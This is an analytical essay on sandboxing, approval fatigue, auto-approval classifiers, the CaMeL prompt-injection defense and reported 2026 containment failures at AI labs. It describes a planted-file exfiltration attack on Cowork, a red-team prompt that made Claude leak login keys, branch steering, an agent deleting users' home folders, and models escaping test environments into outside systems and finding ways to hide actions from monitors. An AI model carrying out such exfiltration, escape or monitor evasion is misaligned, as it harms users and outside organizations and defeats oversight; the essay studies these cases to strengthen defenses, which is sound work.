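An agent might ask to run a command that deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders. Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect an office worker to judge such a request, so Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can reach the folder the user has selected but little else, and the user's passwords stay outside it.

This is a sensible way to choose a boundary, because a prompt is of little use to someone who can't understand it. But it gives developers less isolation by default than office workers, even though developers' computers often hold credentials for their employer's systems.

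### What Anthropic moved out of Cowork's virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the commands. No program outside had the authority to let a command escape, so neither a tired user nor a malicious prompt could cause an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

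The company also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they often broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as a database.

Anthropic says moving the loop had little effect on security, which is plausible because the commands Claude writes still run inside the virtual machine. Moving the tool servers matters more, because the virtual machine no longer limits the damage if an attacker tricks Claude into misusing a server or the server itself is malicious. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software the user might install, and lets administrators decide which to allow.

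Neither change was meant to save memory or processor time. Both Multics and Cowork kept the boundary but put more code on the privileged side, Multics for speed and Cowork for reliability and compatibility.

Companies' security teams complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

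The virtual machine also failed to stop one attack that an outside researcher reported. Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic's servers, so the list of permitted destinations included them. An attacker could place a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account in the user's folder. Claude would follow the instructions and upload the user's other files to that account. Nothing blocked the upload because every connection went to a permitted address. Anthropic fixed this by adding a program that also checks the key and accepts only the key issued for that session.

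### What the approval figures measure

Sandboxes can reduce interruptions as well as damage, because an agent needs less supervision when the operating system limits what it can do. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

Without a sandbox, people get used to clicking "approve", which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the rate at 97% and gives several other figures:

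| What Anthropic measured | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |
| Users who have ever used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because someone who reads every command carefully will also approve 97% if that share is harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the comparison proves little by itself.

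The rules are better evidence of a problem because many of them allow every command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python. A Python program can delete files or start any other program, so such a rule permits nearly everything. Whoever wrote it may only have wanted to avoid approving the same test script repeatedly.

These figures don't measure how many people have stopped using a sandbox. Skipping prompts can be sensible inside a container or virtual machine, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode only there. A developer who does this may be much safer than one who approves every prompt on a laptop with no sandbox. The August post doesn't give the number of bypass sessions that ran in containers or the number of Claude Code users who turn on the sandbox.

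Outside the companies, CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that careful programmers check finished code more closely than the commands that produced it, even though a command can do damage before anyone reviews the code.

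### Why developers loosen the sandbox

Codex provides more direct evidence about sandboxes, because its rules can let commands run outside the sandbox without asking the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One user had a rule that always let Codex start a second copy of itself with the protections off. Ignorance is probably not the main explanation, since these users worked at the company that makes the sandbox.

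Trębacz and colleagues attribute users' decisions to loosen Codex's restrictions to frustration. Codex had to wait for approval to run simple Python scripts or fetch ordinary web pages, so it was hard to leave it working alone. Some users wrote broad rules, and others switched to Full Access.

Some tools don't work in a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 lists Docker, which runs containers, and Watchman, which detects changes to files. It suggests running Docker outside the sandbox and using the testing tool Jest without Watchman. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

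*Claude Code Sandbox* (Emanuel, 2026) describes a security trade-off at the software company makandra. The company's tests needed Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The Linux sandbox can't allow some of these sockets and block others, so the instructions tell developers to allow them all. Emanuel considers the risk acceptable because the agent would otherwise do its job badly or run outside the sandbox more often.

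That argument is reasonable, but it depends on what else is on the computer. Docker accepts instructions through a Unix socket, and a sandboxed command that can reach that socket may be able to take control of the whole machine while the sandbox still appears to be on.

OpenAI chose to sandbox Codex's commands in the developer's existing environment instead of moving them into a virtual machine or container. The company explains that many developers have customized their laptops over time, and copying that setup takes work. Some tools also have to run on the laptop itself. The sandbox leaves most files readable because compilers need files from all over the computer.

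Users who turn the protections off risk losing their files. By July 2026, Codex had deleted some users' home folders, which hold their documents and downloads. 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені*, a Ukrainian report based on an article by the technology site Neowin, says this happened when users had turned on full access and turned off automatic review. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting for the home folder's location, then deleted the real home folder. OpenAI called it an honest mistake by the model, described such cases as very rare, and promised clearer warnings and more safeguards.

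The default sandbox would normally have prevented these file losses, because it doesn't let commands write outside the project. The people who lost files had turned off the protections themselves, although they may not have expected that kind of mistake. When an agent instead leaks a company's data, the company and its customers suffer for a single developer's choice.

### The study with 1,053 testers

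Anthropic's auto mode is meant to address approval fatigue. A separate AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to compare the classifier with people.

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment created for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

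The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more.

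This study is strong evidence that people overlook dangerous commands when they see many prompts, but weaker evidence of how often that happens on real projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also designed and published the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.

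The block rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The August post doesn't give the study's false alarm rate. In Anthropic's March tests, an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The second sample is small, but its actions are closer to what the model does by mistake than commands chosen for an experiment are.

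Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of the difference may come from the kind of work being done, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work.

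The tests compared a classifier with human approval, and not with a sandbox. They don't show that a classifier can replace one.

### Automated approval becomes the default

Auto mode lets Claude edit files in the project without a check, because developers can usually reverse those changes. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. It works in two stages:

1. A quick check answers yes or no and is quick to block. In the March tests, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones.
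2. If the quick check objects, the classifier reasons about the action at more length. This cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%, but raised missed ones to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This makes it harder for Claude or an attacker to manipulate it into approving something. When it makes a mistake, it has usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite their history on the server.

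On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It also stopped charging those customers for the extra computing that auto mode's check uses, so they no longer have a financial reason to turn it off. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the default in the terminal and VS Code on all plans.

The change restores some protection for people who had allowed every Python command, because auto mode ignores such broad rules. Anthropic conceded in March that the change is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) notes that the company still advises users to review high-risk changes themselves.

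OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, as an option in April 2026. The main difference is that Codex normally runs in a sandbox, so a second AI agent reviews only the actions that need to leave it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after automatic approval | 713 |
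| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have seen 720 prompts instead of three. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions in which the agent went too far. The researchers warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and shouldn't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

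A 10% miss rate can add up. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did in the tester study, and an agent attempts ten over several months, the chance that at least one gets through is:

```
1 − 0.89¹⁰ = 0.69, or 69%
```

This assumes the misses are independent. In Codex, the sandbox still limits any dangerous action the agent takes inside it. In Claude Code with the default settings, a command the classifier wrongly approves runs with all the user's permissions.

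Auto mode may also make Claude Code's sandbox less attractive. The benefit developers noticed every day was fewer prompts, and they can now get that without setting up a sandbox. In Codex, the two features support each other because the sandbox leaves fewer actions to review.

OpenAI (2026) says its administrator settings limit its own employees to the sandboxed modes, and employees can't override them to turn on Full Access. Other companies can impose the same restriction, but a developer working alone has no administrator and can turn on Full Access at any time.

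## AI systems divided into parts for safety

A coding agent's sandbox puts a boundary around the whole agent. Developers can also put boundaries inside an AI system, for example so that the part that reads emails from strangers can't control what the system does next.

### Boundaries around an agent and inside it

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mailbox and send email. A sandbox can block its access to other files and websites, but has to let email through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that hidden instructions could make the assistant leak confidential data in an ordinary-looking email. The sandbox can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted, but a boundary inside the assistant might be able to if it tracks where the recipient's address came from.

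Inner boundaries have a different weakness, which is that they usually treat whatever the user types as trusted. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude sent login keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, Claude's training and classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have prevented the leak.

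An agent that handles private data may therefore need both kinds of boundary.

### Separate services or one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that nobody would have a compelling practical reason to build a single AI agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals, which is the form many researchers expected the most capable AI to take. People want particular results, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and no single task requires every skill. Developers could meet these demands with many AI services, each doing a bounded task, and could automate the development of new services too.

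Drexler expected that dividing AI systems into parts would make them safer. Developers could test each part separately, limit what it knows and remembers, and have competing systems check one another's work. He also thought this division would happen naturally, because engineers already build complex products from specialized parts. If he is right, the divisions are useful enough to last without a safety rule requiring them.

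The writer Gwern Branwen makes the opposite case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who wanted AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to the user. Branwen's economic objection is that waiting for a person takes time, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. Suppose a job needs 30 seconds of computing and 30 seconds of human checking, and a new model computes ten times as fast:

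```
with a human check:     30 + 30 = 60 s  becomes  3 + 30 = 33 s   (1.8 times faster)
without a human check:            30 s  becomes            3 s   (10 times faster)
```

A company that keeps the check gets little benefit from the new model, while a competitor that drops it gets all of the improvement. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only giving advice, so it should perform at least as well as one. It may also learn better, because it can choose which data to study and how long to think about a problem.

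Drexler's best reply is that a collection of services can include agents with limited tasks, and another service can coordinate them so that the user sees a single product. He adds that people can guide and monitor the work without approving every step. Branwen's best reply is that some people will want agents with fewer limits, and competition will reward those who use them. Drexler concedes that people will probably build general agents unless somebody prevents it, and he sees no clear boundary between safe services and dangerous agents. Branwen concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain.

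Experience with coding agents supports Branwen's argument about human approval. Users approved nearly every action, and Anthropic then gave most of the work of approving actions to a classifier. Drexler was right that such products would have many parts, since the classifier, the agent loop and the main model are all separate. But dividing a system into parts protects people only if some mechanism limits what each part can do. Drexler gives good reasons to build AI from components, but weaker reasons to expect that companies will pay to enforce the boundaries between them.

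### One email in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, enforces boundaries between the parts of an AI system. It builds on the "dual LLM" design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One language model plans the work and never sees untrusted text. A second, "quarantined" model reads that text but can't use any tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. In simplified form, the planner writes a program like this:

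```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

Suppose an attacker sent that email and hid in it a false address for Bob.

1. The planner writes the program from the user's request alone. The attacker's text can't influence it, because nobody has opened the email yet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the first line. It tags `message` with its source.
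3. The quarantined model reads the email and is fooled. It can return only an email address, so it returns the attacker's.
4. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the planner. Because the address came from `message`, it gets the same tag.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. The address fails, so the interpreter asks the user or refuses.

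The dual LLM design has no such tags and would have sent the email. A misdirected reminder does little harm, but the same trick works when the user asks the assistant to send Bob a confidential document. To prevent this, the tags also record who may read each piece of data, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. If only the user and Bob may read the document, the interpreter won't send it to anyone else.

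CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are labels on data. Unlike a capability in KeyKOS, a tag doesn't give the program that holds it access to anything.

### What an attacker can still do

The planner's program may contain branches, such as sending a contract if the client has accepted and a reminder if not. A false email can make the program send the wrong one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this "branch steering" and accepts the risk, because the attacker can only choose among actions the planner has already written.

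A program's choices can also reveal a secret. If it sends one of two harmless messages depending on a private note, anyone who sees the message learns something about the note. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that tags which track data but ignore such choices aren't enough for every plan.

Some tasks require an assistant to trust the contents of a document. If a user asks it to make whatever payment a letter requests, whoever wrote the letter decides where the money goes. CaMeL is not designed to stop this kind of attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that four independent systems have trouble with the same few cases, and suggests that tracking information flow can't solve them.

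Another problem is that somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is still nervous about designs that require users to think about security policies. If the rules are too strict, the interpreter repeatedly prompts the user to approve new recipients, which can lead to approval fatigue.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

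Researchers usually test these defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with attacks hidden in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later tests of CaMeL found the same strong security but much less usefulness. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 30% of tasks when nobody was attacking. The *LLMbda Calculus* paper also found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules on, but that the number of completed tasks fell sharply. Without the tags and rules, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, despite the separation between planner and reader.

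The choice of models and rules may explain much of the large difference between 77% and 30%. Both later papers also present competing designs, so their researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL well than its own designers did. A company would have to test CaMeL on its own tasks before relying on either number.

Two other papers with competing designs, *ToolFence* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026), measured the average time per AgentDojo task:

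| Test | Model | Undefended | CaMeL | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max | 6.3 s | 81.7 s | 13 |
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini | 11.5 s | 165.5 s | 14 |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama | 14.2 s | 105.4 s | 7 |

Crossing a boundary between processes adds microseconds, while CaMeL adds more than a minute per task. Much of CaMeL's delay comes from repeated calls to the model as it writes and corrects its program, according to *ToolFence*. Models that make fewer programming mistakes could therefore reduce the delay.

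Estimates of the extra computing CaMeL needs also vary. *Kairos* (2026) cites the CaMeL paper's own figures of about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens. In the *AttriGuard* tests with Gemini, CaMeL used about 11 times the input tokens and 28 times the output tokens.

The added dollar cost can still be small. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running 17 tasks cost $5.40, or about $0.32 per task, which rose to $1.08 per task with the most expensive additional check. These figures exclude the cost of a model that ran on the researchers' own machines. *SPIDES* (2026), a defense for browser agents that also uses a quarantined model, cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 for an undefended agent.

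Unfinished tasks may cost a company more than the additional computing does. Suppose each completed task saves an employee ten minutes, worth $5. If the completion rate falls from 84% to 77%, the company loses 7% of $5, or 35 cents per task attempted. If it falls to 30%, the company loses $2.70. Most companies would probably turn the protection off if they were losing that much per task, however cheap the tokens were.

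### Six restricted designs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They recommend restricting what an agent can do so that any untrusted text it reads can't trigger a harmful action. Their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes six designs for doing this. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

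| Design | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request that isn't on the list | Very little through outside data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Changing the plan after seeing a result | Change the contents of an action, such as the text of an email |
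| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Tasks that don't divide into independent pieces | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's answers without seeing them | Plans that depend on what a document says | Supply a false answer, such as a wrong address |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program first | Steps the planner can't foresee | Supply false data, unless tags and rules stop it |
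| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer may need | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

How much usefulness a design gives up for safety depends on the task. To send today's schedule to the boss, an assistant has to read the calendar and then write an email, and nothing in the calendar should change those two steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness from a fixed plan, provided the plan can handle details such as an unknown number of recipients.

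A coding agent is much harder to restrict in this way. It runs a test, reads the error message and decides what to do next. That message may include text from a stranger's library. Users may also ask an agent to follow the instructions in a project's README file. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defenses can't support tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Some support them by requiring a person's approval, which brings back the delays and approval fatigue that developers wanted to avoid.

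Companies already use looser versions of these designs. Anthropic says a sub-agent can read untrusted content and return structured facts to the main agent instead of the raw text. It also warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than the original content, since that content may have manipulated the sub-agent. A fixed format helps only if it leaves no room for instructions, as a yes-or-no answer does, because a free-text field such as "summary" can still carry them.

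CaMeL's published measurements come from benchmarks, so they can't show whether a company would keep it in a paid product for years. For now, the pressure on these boundaries mostly affects whether anyone adopts them at all.

### Containment failures at the laboratories

AI companies also need to isolate models they haven't released. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

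The OpenAI models were running without their usual safeguards because the company expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Relaxing one protection because another is in place can be reasonable, but then a single failure can expose outsiders to a model with few other restraints.

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

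OpenAI also reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet, keeping some for recording measurements, logging and checking logins. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access anyway and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

During this second pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept a limited connection. Each connection had a legitimate purpose, like the permitted connection to Anthropic's own servers in Cowork, but together they gave the models many possible ways out. OpenAI repaired the flaws and notified the makers of the affected software. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents found no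 route to the internet that was trivial to exploit without being detected by its monitors.

Training resumed without internet access on October 1, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes building an "offline world" for this work. It also notes that models in development may not have finished safety training, so they differ from the models customers use.

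The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two outside AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

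OpenAI strengthened this boundary under pressure and only after two escapes, much as Microsoft acted on security software after the CrowdStrike outage. It is too early to tell whether the change will last. OpenAI plans to block internet access only until it decides for itself that it has adequate safeguards. Models that will later work on the web may be harder to train offline, which would give OpenAI a reason to reconnect them.

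### Who pays, and who can remove the boundary

| Boundary | Who pays | Who suffers without it | Who can remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval of an AI service's advice | The company using it, through slower work | Anyone a wrong action affects | The company using it |
| CaMeL in an email assistant | The maker, for computing, and users, who wait longer and get fewer tasks done | Users and the people who write to them | The maker, or whoever sets the rules |
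| Offline training | The AI developer | Organizations whose systems the models could reach | The AI developer |

Offline training has the largest mismatch between who pays for it and who benefits. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Those organizations had no say in how OpenAI contained its models. If they could make OpenAI pay for the damage, it would have a stronger financial reason to keep the isolation in place after public attention fades.

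Competition encourages developers to give agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine. It explains that as agents become able to do the work of a whole team, not using them means giving up more. But in April 2026, Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model could do too much damage to release at the time.

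Even a model that resists most prompt injections can still need inner boundaries like CaMeL's, despite the delays they add. Small chances of failure add up over repeated attempts, as they do when a classifier misses some dangerous actions. In one test that Anthropic cites, single prompt-injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt their prompts over 100 attempts succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time.

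Business customers could refuse to give an AI assistant access to their mail unless its maker can show how it handles malicious messages. That could push makers to divide their assistants into isolated parts, but customers would find it difficult to check a boundary inside someone else's product.

Outside audits, which Illinois lawmakers took up in Senate Bill 315, could help with this. As with payment card audits, the effect would depend on what auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a sandbox would learn little, since OpenAI had one in July. METR and Redwood's review was more useful because it looked for ways around the protections, and it would be even more useful if they could test the repairs.

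AI companies could also commit to safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company's argument for training a dangerous model depends on the model having no internet access, reconnecting it would invalidate the argument, and the company would have to write a new one before continuing. Certification protects the partitions in aircraft computers in much the same way. However, an aviation authority can ground the aircraft, while an AI company that reviews its own safety case can accept a weaker argument.
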